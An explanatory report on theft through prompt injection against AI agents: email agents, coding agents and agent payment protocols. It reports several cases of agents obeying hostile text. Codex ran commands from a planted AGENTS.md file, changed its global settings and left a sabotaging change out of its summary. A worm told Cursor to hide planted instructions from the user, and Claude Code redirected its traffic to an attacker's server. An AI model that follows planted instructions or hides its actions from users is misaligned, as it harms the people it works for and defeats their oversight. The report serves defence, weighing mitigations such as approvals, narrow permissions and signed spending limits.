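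Such an agent could also help a thief steal security codes, which are hard to steal because they expire quickly. The thief could request a password reset and have the agent forward the code minutes later. The agent would need to be able to send mail as well as read it.

Manus, which Meta bought in late 2025, runs on rented computers in the cloud. Zhang (2026) reports in *Meta's Manus AI Reveals Sandbox Architecture Behind Autonomous Agent Tasks* that it gives each task its own isolated virtual machine. This isolation protects the user's own computer but does less to protect the outside accounts the user has connected. According to *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a rating page from the security vendor Adversa AI, these accounts can include GitHub and the payment service Stripe, and incoming email can start Manus.

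In 2026 researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Manus. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognized the first version as malicious and warned the user. The researchers then disguised the instructions as unusual-looking code. Manus decoded it, ran it, and warned the user only afterwards. The code was harmless and the researchers did not report stealing anything, but running an attacker's code is a serious step towards theft. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's reward programme, and the attack no longer works.

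Salt Labs' result doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) points out that tests of agents are often small or purely simulated, or cover only a few of the ways hostile text can arrive. It tests agents such as OpenClaw with attacks sent through email, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats.

What people connect to their agents matters as much as how easily the agents obey strangers. TechRadar quotes a 2026 survey by Menlo Ventures on what consumers have let agents use:

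| Type of account or software | Share of consumers |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browser | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendar | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so it has a reason to present AI as popular. It is also unclear whether the shares refer to all consumers or only to those who use agents. If one adult in ten used an agent and the shares referred to those users, only 2% of adults would have connected a financial account. In the nationally representative survey of 5,031 US adults used for Menlo's previous edition (Carolan, Martin and colleagues, 2025), 61% had used AI in the past six months, but using AI at all is much more common than giving an agent access to a bank account.

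An agent with access to a financial account may only be able to see the balance. Access to email may be more useful to a thief, because password resets arrive there.

### How many agents outsiders can start

Nobody seems to publish the number of agents that start running when a stranger messages them. The largest figure available is the 50 million agents in Microsoft's Agent 365, up by over 11 million in three months. In Mint's account of the announcement, the chief executive did not define what the figure covers.

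Microsoft's 50 million agents could include some that only answer employees' questions, some that run on a schedule, and some that were built once and forgotten. Forgotten agents are common enough that ServiceNow's management software flags those that nobody has used for 90 days. If one in 1,000 of Microsoft's agents accepted messages from outsiders, there would be 50,000 such agents, and if one in 100 did, there would be 500,000, but no published evidence favours either number.

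Companies probably have far fewer inboxes run by agents than employees with copilots, because a company with thousands of employees may have only a handful of customer-service addresses. But each of these agents may be worth more to a thief, since it can reach the records of many customers.

### What approval steps and narrow permissions would prevent

Companies can defend these agents without solving prompt injection. They can require a person to approve risky actions, limit what the agent may do, or have ordinary software decide the order of steps. Someone who expects no crime wave could reasonably argue that these measures would remove most of the danger.

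Costello argues that attacks like his first one on ServiceNow succeed only when the agents' tools run without supervision, and he advises companies to have a person confirm every change to a record and every outgoing email. After Capsule's findings, Salesforce made human confirmation the default for actions that its agents take by email.

Human approval uses up time the agent was supposed to save. If a company gets 1,000 customer emails a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each reply, the checks take more than eight hours. People also get tired of checking. Supabase recommends manual approval but warns its users that this fatigue "will happen", and advises them to make sure no part of a request is hidden off the screen. Checking only unusual actions, such as an email to an unfamiliar address or a request for many records at once, would take less time.

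Requiring approval also fails if the attacker can give it. In Costello's second attack, the ServiceNow agent asked for confirmation before it created the account. He was already posing as the administrator, so he waited a few seconds and told it to proceed.

Some agents lose less usefulness than others when their permissions are narrowed. Zenity's agent only had to write to the company's own employees. If its email tool had refused all other addresses, the researchers could not have made the agent send them the records, and customers would have noticed no difference. Zenity recommends limiting which senders can start an agent. This works well for an inbox that receives invoices from 20 known suppliers, although a criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. It does not suit a customer-service address that must accept email from anyone.

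An agent that answers customers directly needs a different limit. The company could check who the customer is and then let the agent fetch only that customer's records. This follows the rule that David C passed on, that an agent should have no more privileges than the outsider whose text it reads. The agent could not then compare customers or notice that two of them had reported the same fault.

Fixed workflows restrict the model further. It might only sort each email into one of ten categories, after which ordinary software takes over. An injection could then send a complaint to the wrong department, but could not make the software export a database. ServiceNow's older chatbot similarly follows only the paths its developers have laid out. But fixed workflows can't handle requests that nobody foresaw, which is a large part of what companies want from agents. Supabase suggests a compromise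 called CaMeL, in which one model reads the untrusted text and a separate one decides what to do.

For many routine business tasks, these limits would probably make theft unprofitable without costing much. They are less suitable for personal agents, whose owners want help with whatever comes up. A security researcher who found flaws in one popular personal agent told 404 Media that owners should grant it only the access it needs and run it in isolation. He added that none of this advice was new. Computer users have long ignored such advice, which suggests that some owners will too.

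Businesses may not do much better, because most of these protections depend on someone choosing them. Copilot Studio lets any employee build an agent, including people with no security training, and Microsoft's own showcase was an agent that any email could start. A criminal could look for companies that had not changed such settings. Vendors can do more about this than individual customers, because a safer default also protects customers who never change their settings and can remove thousands of targets in a day.

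## Coding agents that hold repository and cloud secrets

A coding agent reads, writes and runs code for a software developer. If the developer asks it to fix a bug, the agent searches the project's files, edits some of them, installs any software the project needs and runs the tests. Cursor, Cline, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples.

An agent that answers email can often work with a few narrow permissions, but a coding agent has to run commands, which can do almost anything the developer could do on the same computer. Developers' computers also hold keys to other systems, so a coding agent probably offers criminals a more direct way to make money than an office copilot does.

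### What the agent can reach

On a laptop, a coding agent usually runs under the developer's own user account. It can open whatever the developer can open, unless a sandbox (a set of limits on the files and networks a program may use) prevents it. This includes the source code and any secrets on the machine. A secret is a password, key or token that lets software into another service. Many secrets are in predictable places:

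- SSH keys log the developer into servers and code repositories.
- Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start. They often contain database passwords, and developers commonly save them in files named ".env".
- Publishing tokens let the developer release packages (ready-made pieces of code) through public libraries such as npm, which serves JavaScript programmers.
- Cloud keys can start, copy or delete rented computers at a provider such as Amazon.

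Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, found flaws in the small web browsers built into several coding tools. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), one click on a file in a malicious project let that file read the whole disk in three of the products. On the researchers' own machine, the file collected SSH keys, .env files and npm tokens.

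Coding agents also work in build systems, the servers that automatically test, package and release software. These systems need publishing tokens and cloud keys, and they usually run with nobody watching.

### What strangers can write

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a problem report) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public project. Most programs also depend on packages written by strangers, and an agent may read those packages' comments and documentation.

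The Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* describes the file of that name as a simple, open format for guiding coding agents. A team might use it to explain how to run the project's tests. Developers want agents to obey this file, so an attacker who can write one doesn't have to disguise an instruction as data. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, Waizman (2026) found that Codex, running unattended, carried out a malicious line in the file before it looked at the user's request.

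An attacker can manipulate a coding agent without having access to the project it works on. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's researchers hid code in a package that a project used. The package wrote its own AGENTS.md file, and Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left the change out of its summary.

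The model also reads a description of each tool it may use, and the tool's publisher writes that description. Developers can install "skills", which are bundles of instructions for a particular kind of task. CyberProof, a security company, investigated a real attack that used a skill installed in a coding agent to steal credentials.

An agent can go wrong even when nobody has written anything hostile. Many companies publish a file named llms.txt on their websites to guide AI systems. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup checked 6,214 domains of defence contractors, technology companies and other large firms. The files on 120 sites pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and published harmless packages that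 contacted their server when run.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers received a signal from a machine at a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and that a few dozen more followed. The machines belonged to real companies that the researchers had not contacted, whereas most demonstrations use systems that the researchers set up themselves.

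### How one token can reach thousands of machines

An npm package can run its own code as soon as a developer installs it, and many computers fetch new versions automatically. A thief with the publishing token for a popular package can therefore release a malicious version that runs on every machine that installs it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

It changes the economics of injection. A successful EchoLeak email would have exposed one employee's data, so a thief who wanted 1,000 victims needed 1,000 copilots to obey. With a publishing token, one obedient agent may be enough. The thief's income from it is roughly

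G = n × s × v

where n is the number of machines that install the malicious version before someone removes it, s is the share of them that hold usable secrets, and v is the average value of those secrets to the thief.

Suppose a criminal files issues containing hidden instructions with 1,000 projects, and only one project's agent obeys and gives up a publishing token. The criminal uses the token to publish a malicious version of that project's software. If 4,000 machines install it and one in 20 holds secrets worth $50, the criminal makes $10,000. That is an average of $10 for each project attacked, including the 999 where the injection failed.

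The calculation assumes that the one success is in a package people use, but most packages go unused. Security companies also watch popular projects most closely, which keeps n low.

### Four attacks on coding tools

The best-documented cases differ in how much they had to do with injection.

| Case | How the attacker got in | What the agent did | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A GitHub token with too much power | Nothing, because the code that called it failed | None, according to Amazon |
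| Nx, August 2025 | An ordinary programming flaw | Listed files for malware already on the machine | Thousands of secrets |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably injection through a GitHub issue | Probably ran the attacker's commands | A publishing token |
| AGENTS.md file, October 2026 | Injection, through a file of unknown origin | Tried to install a malicious package | None known |

#### Amazon Q

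Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. In July 2025 an attacker placed malicious code in the extension's public repository, and Amazon shipped it to customers in the next release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the break-in, which did not involve injection, to a GitHub token in Amazon's build system that had too much access.

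JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the attacker's code was written to call the Amazon Q agent on the developer's computer and ask it for commands to wipe that computer and the developer's cloud resources. According to AWS, a syntax error stopped the code from running and no customer's systems changed.

The attacker who added data-wiping commands to the Amazon Q Developer extension claimed to be exposing "AI security theater", CyberInsider reports, and wiping computers makes no money for a thief. The compromised version was released on 17 July and nobody noticed the problem until 23 July, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. A thief with working code would have had six days to collect secrets.

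#### Nx

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with 4.6 million downloads a week on npm. On 26 August 2025 an attacker began publishing malicious versions of it. npm removed them about four hours later.

The attacker got in through the title of a pull request. Nx's build system inserted each title into a command, so a command written in a title would run on the server. The attacker used this to steal an npm publishing token. The project's official advisory, which Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx* reproduces, describes the vulnerability as a flaw in an ordinary script. It resembles SQL injection and involves no language model.

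*Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) describes how the malware looked for three coding agents (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) on victims' machines and prompted any it found to list interesting files. The malware then read those files itself. It also took GitHub tokens, npm settings and environment variables without the agents' help, and uploaded everything to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

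Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* places this in the tradition of "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted programs already on the machine. The agents probably contributed little. One version of the prompt was mostly file names associated with cryptocurrency wallets and keys, which a few lines of ordinary code could have searched for.

Counts of the damage vary. Gooding and her colleagues at the security company Socket found more than 1,000 victim accounts within a day. BeyondMachines reports that the security company Wiz documented over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials and about 20,000 leaked files. lf32's blog post *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (October 2025) gives totals of 2,180 accounts, 7,200 repositories and 2,349 verified credentials.

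The later figures may include a second wave of the attack. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that on 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to log in to victims' accounts and make private repositories public.

Nx averages about 110,000 downloads in four hours, so Socket's count amounts to roughly one victim account per 110 downloads. The share of infected machines that leaked secrets was probably much higher, because many downloads are of older versions or are repeat downloads by build systems.

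#### Cline

On 21 December 2025, the makers of Cline set up a Claude-based agent to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing an issue, and it could run commands on the build server.

The agent had no permission to change Cline's source code. However, it shared temporary storage with the process that released a new test version every night. Khan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an attacker could exploit this:

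1. The attacker files an issue whose title contains instructions, and the agent runs the attacker's program.
2. The program plants altered files in the shared storage.
3. The nightly release loads those files, which copy its publishing tokens and send them to the attacker.

Khan, a security researcher, tested the first step on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his command in every attempt. The nightly tokens could also publish regular versions of Cline, which had about five million installs.

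He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply for more than five weeks. When he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour. But when the company replaced its tokens, it deleted the wrong npm token, as Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent.

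Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counted about 4,000 downloads of the compromised version in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. His company, StepSecurity, had flagged it after 14 minutes.

The attacker probably got in through injection, though nobody has proved it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the storage between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything, and he considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the attack to a bug hunter who had come across Khan's test code. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who carried out the attack or why.

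Likhith considered it dangerous to install OpenClaw secretly because OpenClaw can run commands and read credentials. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, rated the impact as low. He noted that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the installation did not start the background service that would have let anyone control it. Cline says the attacker took no user data.

The Cline case is good evidence that one stolen token can compromise many machines, although the attacker apparently did not try to make money from it. A thief with the same token could have released a program that steals secrets, and it would have run on up to 4,000 machines, one for each download.

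#### The AGENTS.md file

According to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026 that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install function-color, a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. Forever suspects a website, because a site can save a file there without a click. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they give no such warning for a text file. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) adds that the file looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines. Coding agents refuse a short request to install the package.

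Forever then tried the file on Codex, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious package. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed its settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too.

Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers had to write a different file for it. In about half of their tests, Claude Code redirected its own traffic to a server they controlled. This gave them the user's login token, which they could use to take over the account. Help Net Security quotes the researchers as saying there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

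Of the four cases, this is the clearest sign of criminals trying injection themselves. The file targeted Codex, and the package belonged to a criminal campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. However, the attempt was on one machine, and the only source is a company that sells protection against such attempts. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever stopped the attempt before it could do any meaningful damage.

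### How many developers are exposed

Cline now says that 11 million developers use its Visual Studio Code extension. The company's figure does not show how many of them use the agent regularly or keep valuable secrets on the same machine.

The number of users is also a poor guide to how many would fall for a particular trick. An attacker who plants a file through a website needs a visitor who later starts an agent in the Downloads folder. About half of Forever's customers do this at least sometimes, and Claude Code has started there more than 1,300 times, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. But these customers are organizations that pay to have their agents monitored, so they probably use agents more than most developers do.

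A thief's opportunities to steal publishing tokens depend on how many popular projects let an agent read strangers' text on a server that can run commands. Khan notes that another security company, Aikido, had described the same mistake before he published his findings on Cline. Other projects have presumably made it too.

### Why secrets are easier to turn into money

Software can recognize stolen secrets, so a thief doesn't have to read through them, whereas reading 1,000 fragments of stolen office data may take days. GitHub tokens, for example, begin with a few fixed letters, which the Nx malware checked for.

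Software can also test a secret immediately by trying to log in with it. At one test per second, a thief would need about 39 minutes to check all 2,349 credentials that lf32 counted in the Nx attack.

A working secret can pay in several ways:

- With the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, a thief can move the money directly. Nobody can reverse the transfer, so the thief doesn't need money mules.
- A cloud key gives the thief computing power at the owner's expense, which he can use to mine cryptocurrency or sell to others.
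- A publishing token opens another package, whose users have secrets of their own. Each theft can thus pay for the next.
- A login token for an AI service, like the one Forever's researchers captured, provides use of a paid account.

A thief has to use stolen secrets quickly, because owners can replace them once they know about the theft, and a cloud provider may notice a sudden jump in use. Nx's maintainers told everyone affected to replace their tokens and passwords.

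It is unclear how much the Nx attackers earned. They put the stolen files in public repositories, where rivals and defenders could also download them. A professional thief would presumably have kept the files private. But the attackers also searched for wallet files, which suggests that they wanted money, and Gooding and colleagues found that they revised their prompts between versions.

### Malware that steals the same secrets without an agent

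A sceptic could still doubt that injection adds much, because thieves already spread malware through packages, and it can collect keys from a disk without using an agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised npm packages in three incidents, including Nx. Criminals also disguise malware as popular AI tools. Kaspersky's *Malware disguised as AI agents* describes one such program that steals browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from people looking for an agent to install.

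Attackers can also exploit ordinary software flaws in coding tools. SC Media reports that in 2026 Wiz found Amazon Q Developer could run commands from a project's settings files as soon as a developer opened the project, which could expose cloud keys. The attack did not depend on the model following malicious instructions. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) notes that the developer first had to mark the project as trusted. This may be a weak safeguard, since Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" because a coding agent is unusable without that approval.

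Sceptics are right that a coding agent adds little danger when an attacker can already run code on the machine. OpenAI responded similarly to NVIDIA's report, concluding that the AGENTS.md trick did not significantly increase the danger from a malicious package. An agent may still help such attackers hide. Field Effect investigated a case in which a Cursor agent downloaded and ran AMOS Stealer, a program that criminals use to steal data. The investigators found the theft hard to spot because coding agents also routinely download scripts and read many files. Tenable describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that plants instructions for Cursor and tells the model not to mention them to the user.

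Injection matters more for an attacker who has no code on the machine yet. In both the Nx and Cline cases, the attacker's way in was a title that any GitHub user could write. The Nx attacker needed a programming mistake in a script, which the maintainers could correct once they understood it, whereas Cline's agent could itself turn text into commands. Rizwan writes that letting a model do this with untrusted text is equivalent to giving every GitHub user access to the server's command line.

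Criminals already steal secrets for profit, and coding agents give them new ways to do it. A gang that steals secrets through malicious packages already has malware and a way to sell what it steals, so it could try prompt injection without building much. Whether it does will depend on how hard its current methods become. Exploiting an ordinary software flaw gives the same result every time, whereas a prompt injection may stop working when the model changes.

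Several defences make either method less useful to attackers. Cline removed its issue-sorting agent and stopped using shared storage in its release process. It also replaced long-lived npm tokens with credentials issued for each release, which leaves much less to steal. Nx made a similar change.

People who install packages can protect themselves by waiting before they install new versions. StepSecurity sells a check that by default rejects any npm version less than two days old, reasoning that defenders catch most malicious releases within a day. A team with that rule would have avoided the malicious versions of both Nx and Cline. Two days would have been too short for the malicious version of the Amazon Q extension, which went unnoticed for six days.

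## How an AI agent is given the power to pay

A thief who steals a company's files or keys still has to sell or use them. With an agent that can pay, he might skip this step, because he only has to get it to pay the wrong person.

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number, or to let it use a browser in which the owner has saved one. The agent can then spend up to the card's limit at any shop that accepts the card. Payment and technology companies want tighter controls, and since 2025 they have published several agent payment protocols, which are sets of rules for how an agent proves to a merchant or bank that it is authorized to pay. These rules can limit how much a manipulated agent spends and where, but they are much less able to ensure that it buys the right thing.

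### How an ordinary card payment works

A cardholder types a card number into a shop's website. The shop, or merchant, sends a payment request through a payment processor to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network forwards the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the purchase within seconds. This step is called authorization, and the money usually moves some days later. If the cardholder complains that he never made the purchase or never received the goods, the issuer can take the money back from the merchant's bank, which normally recovers it from the merchant. This is called a chargeback, and the merchant can contest it with evidence such as a delivery record.

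### What changes when software pays

Card payments work on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for AP2, which Google introduced in September 2025, when an agent does the buying, the merchant can't tell whether the user authorized the purchase or whether the agent's request matches what the user wanted. It is also unclear who is accountable if something goes wrong.

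Merchants also have to tell customers' agents from criminals' bots. Fraudsters use automated programs to test stolen card numbers, and shops have long blocked visitors that look automated. Two lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, point out that a shop with this policy will now turn away paying customers' agents, because the two kinds of software can look very similar at the checkout.

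One answer is a separate card for the agent. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026), a guide from a company that sells such cards, explains that the agent asks the issuer's software for a virtual card, which is a card number with rules attached. When the agent uses it, the issuer checks:

- whether the amount is within the limit for one purchase and for the total;
- whether the merchant belongs to a permitted category;
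- whether the agent has made too many purchases in a short time;
- whether the merchant is in a permitted region.

If any check fails, the issuer declines the payment. A card limited to $50 a month at software companies can't be used to buy a $400 gift card, even if an attacker has manipulated the agent into trying. Ordinary software makes these checks, so an attacker can't get around them with persuasive text.

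Most of the newer designs also use digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret, but anyone may have the matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

### Visa's signed requests

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop recognize agents that Visa has approved. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent adds a signature to each request it sends to the shop's website. The shop's software rebuilds the signed text from the request and uses the agent's public key to check the signature against that text. VentureBeat reports that shops compare the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents.

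The agent can also send signed information about the customer and the payment. Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, an outside guide, says the agent makes all of these signatures with the same private key. Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* explains that the payment information is optional, so an agent can also use the shop's usual checkout.

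The signature identifies the agent, but spending limits have to come from the card or token it pays with. The agent's maker decides whether a person has to confirm the purchase. An approved agent that has followed a hidden instruction would still sign with the right key, so the shop would still treat it as trusted.

Visa Intelligent Commerce is Visa's wider set of services for shopping agents. Ramp describes it as live, but Visa says it is still rolling out the product, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026).

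### Mastercard's record of what the user wanted

Mastercard's Agent Pay system registers agents and gives them tokens that stand in for the card number, according to Legal Context Protocol. A changing security code lets an agent enter a token in the card fields that shops already have.

A companion specification, Verifiable Intent, records what the user told the agent to do. Mastercard developed it with Google, and Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent (VI)* lists it as a draft, version 0.1. The issuer signs a credential that links the user to a card and lasts about a year. The user then signs the agent's instructions and the limits on them. A draft submitted to the IETF lists the available limits on merchants, items, payees, amounts, total budgets and repeat purchases.

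The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, says that before an agent can complete a purchase, the user must confirm the intent to pay through a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. The user may do this long before the agent chooses what to buy. In that case, The Paypers reports, the merchant receives enough information to decide whether to ask the user to confirm again.

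Visa and Mastercard purchases still go through the card networks, so a chargeback remains possible in principle. But neither company's signatures determine whether a customer would win a chargeback if someone else had manipulated the agent.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's single-use token

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a user buy from a shop through an assistant such as ChatGPT. Its main safeguard is a token that works for only one purchase.

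The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* describes how this token is created. The assistant's software sends the card details to a payment service with an "allowance", which must include a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. The request must also contain at least one fraud signal, such as a score for the likelihood that someone is testing stolen cards. The service stores the card and returns a token that stands for it.

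Suppose the allowance is for $100 at one shop. A thief who copies the token can't use it at another shop or for another order at the same shop, so it is worth far less than the bearer tokens that open a mailbox or a code repository.

The user does not sign any part of this request, and the software's signature is optional. The request has no field to record whether a person approved the final cart, so getting that approval is left to the assistant. The token always represents a card, so the remedy is again a chargeback.

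### Stablecoin payments with x402

Cards are a poor fit for an agent that needs to buy a few cents' worth of data from a service it has never used. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created the x402 protocol for such purchases. The protocol often uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to match the value of a currency such as the dollar.

Mastercard uses x402 in Agent Pay for Machines, a service for companies whose agents buy from other software. PSM's *Mastercard представила інструмент для автоматизованих платежів ШІ-агентів* describes how a purchase works:

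1. A company sets the agent's task, its budget and the operations it may carry out.
2. The agent asks a supplier for something, and the supplier replies with a request for payment.
3. The agent signs a payment voucher within the budget.
4. The supplier checks the voucher and delivers.
5. The supplier collects the money, sometimes much later.

In one demonstration, a marketing agency had an agent plan a campaign for a protein bar. The agent paid for research on social media and then for eight images, making nine payments to two suppliers under a single approval. Phonandroid's *Mastercard laisse désormais des IA payer à votre place* adds that all the money moved in stablecoins and that suppliers can save up vouchers to cash in together. Developers can now try Mastercard's service, but the company has not launched it widely.

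Mastercard also uses a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, to store the permissions people give their agents. Bitcoinist's *Mastercard Just Built A Payment Network For AI Agents* explains that several parties can then check whether an agent is staying within its permissions, without relying on one company to confirm it.

No issuer can order a chargeback on a stablecoin transfer, so once it has settled, the company usually has to ask the supplier for a refund. x402 therefore gives a thief who poses as a supplier a better chance of keeping the money. Late settlement might leave time to stop a suspicious payment, but by then an honest supplier has already delivered. The main protection is therefore a small budget.

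### A $120 limit for running shoes

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, does more than the other designs to separate what the user permits from what the agent decides. It is based on "mandates", which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay.

The names of these mandates have changed. In the original version, as PayPal describes it, the user signed an "intent mandate" in advance or approved a "cart mandate" on the spot. *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of an intent mandate from a buyer who wants running shoes as soon as they go on sale and authorizes a maximum price, size and colour. In the current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a "checkout mandate" covers the goods and a "payment mandate" covers the money. Either can be open, meaning it contains limits, or closed, meaning it covers one finished purchase. Google has since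 donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance.

Suppose a user wants a particular running shoe in her size and will pay up to $120. She gives the task to her agent and goes to work.

1. **The agent drafts the limits.** An open checkout mandate names the shoe and the shop. An open payment mandate names the same shop, sets the maximum at $120 and gives an expiry time.
2. **The user signs them.** A screen run by ordinary software, without a language model, shows her the limits. She approves with her fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so nobody without the matching private key can use them.
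3. **The shop signs the cart.** When the price drops to $109, the agent puts a pair in the cart. The shop's signature confirms the item, the price and the terms.
4. **The agent signs the purchase.** It writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a short code computed from the cart, which would no longer match if anyone changed the cart.
5. **The wallet checks the payment.** The company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures and the limits. Since $109 is less than $120 and the shop is the right one, it issues a token for this payment.
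6. **The shop checks the goods.** It confirms that the cart is the one it signed and that the user allowed this shoe.
7. **The payment goes through.** The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. The issuer then approves or declines as usual, and it can ask the user to confirm first.

Finally, the shop and its processor return signed receipts. The process is shorter when the user is present, because she sees the finished cart and signs the closed mandates herself. If she is absent and the shop finds the order too vague, it can call her back to confirm it.

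AP2's *Checkout Mandate* gives a similar example, the purchase of $199 sneakers, in which the permission lasts one hour. AP2 recommends making this period as short as the task allows. But a user waiting for a sale may have to allow weeks, and her agent will be reading web pages throughout while holding a signed permission to spend.

A small software mistake could also raise the agent's spending limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a purchase in cents, so $120 is written as 12000. But its example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that made the same mistake and read 12000 as dollars would let the agent spend up to $12,000.

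AP2 relies on other systems to move money. Its first version supports cards, and its developers plan to add instant bank transfers and digital currencies. Whether a user can reverse a payment therefore depends on the payment method.

| Design | Who signs | What is limited | Does a person confirm? | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent | Depends on the card or token | Depends on the agent | Card dispute |
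| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Issuer and user, among others | Merchant, items, amount, budget, repeats | The instructions, and sometimes the cart | Card dispute |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Signature optional | One merchant, one checkout, amount, time | Depends on the assistant | Card dispute |
| AP2 | User, merchant and agent | Merchant, items, amount, budget, repeats, time | The limits or the finished cart | Depends on how the user pays |
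| x402 in Agent Pay for Machines | Agent | Budget and permitted operations | The budget only | Usually only by a refund |

### What a manipulated agent could still do

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to check the mandates. In the running-shoe example, an agent compromised by prompt injection could not spend $500 or pay a shop that the user had not approved.

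The user had already chosen the shoe and the shop, so the agent could not pick a bad product either. It could still pay $119 when it could have waited and paid $109, or miss the sale altogether. More seriously, it might order extra pairs or have the shoes sent to somebody else, as explained below.

People also want agents to choose products for them, which gives an attacker more to influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to choose good running shoes under $120. The agent reads reviews and product pages, then drafts a list of acceptable shoes for her to sign. A dishonest seller has hidden an instruction in his product page for agents to recommend his shoe above all others, and the agent adds it to the list with a favorable description. The user has never heard of the brand, but she asked for help because she knows little about running shoes, so she approves it.

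The agent then buys a poor pair of shoes for $119, and every signature is genuine. The signatures prove that the seller offered the shoes at that price and that the user permitted the purchase, but they don't show why the agent chose them.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) also argues that AP2's mandates protect a transaction while it is carried out but not the reasoning that leads to it. The researchers built a version of AP2's process for purchases made with the user present, with separate agents for the shopper, merchant, payment processor and wallet, and attacked it with prompt injection.

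In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the current version of AP2. Messages from other agents and results from tools can shape a purchase before anyone signs it, and AP2's signatures do not cover them. Aviv found no complete public deployment to examine, and tested a purpose-built system instead. The tests show weaknesses in the design, but an attack on a real purchase would also have to get past the issuer's fraud checks.

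AP2's developers accept that an agent compromised by prompt injection may choose bad products, and they respond that the signed limits cap the loss. That is reasonable for a single purchase such as a pair of shoes, but the cap can be higher than it looks.

A user can let an agent reuse a mandate, for instance to reorder pet food. A limit of $120 a month for a year allows $1,440 in total. AP2 offers a separate limit on the total budget, but the user or her agent has to include it.

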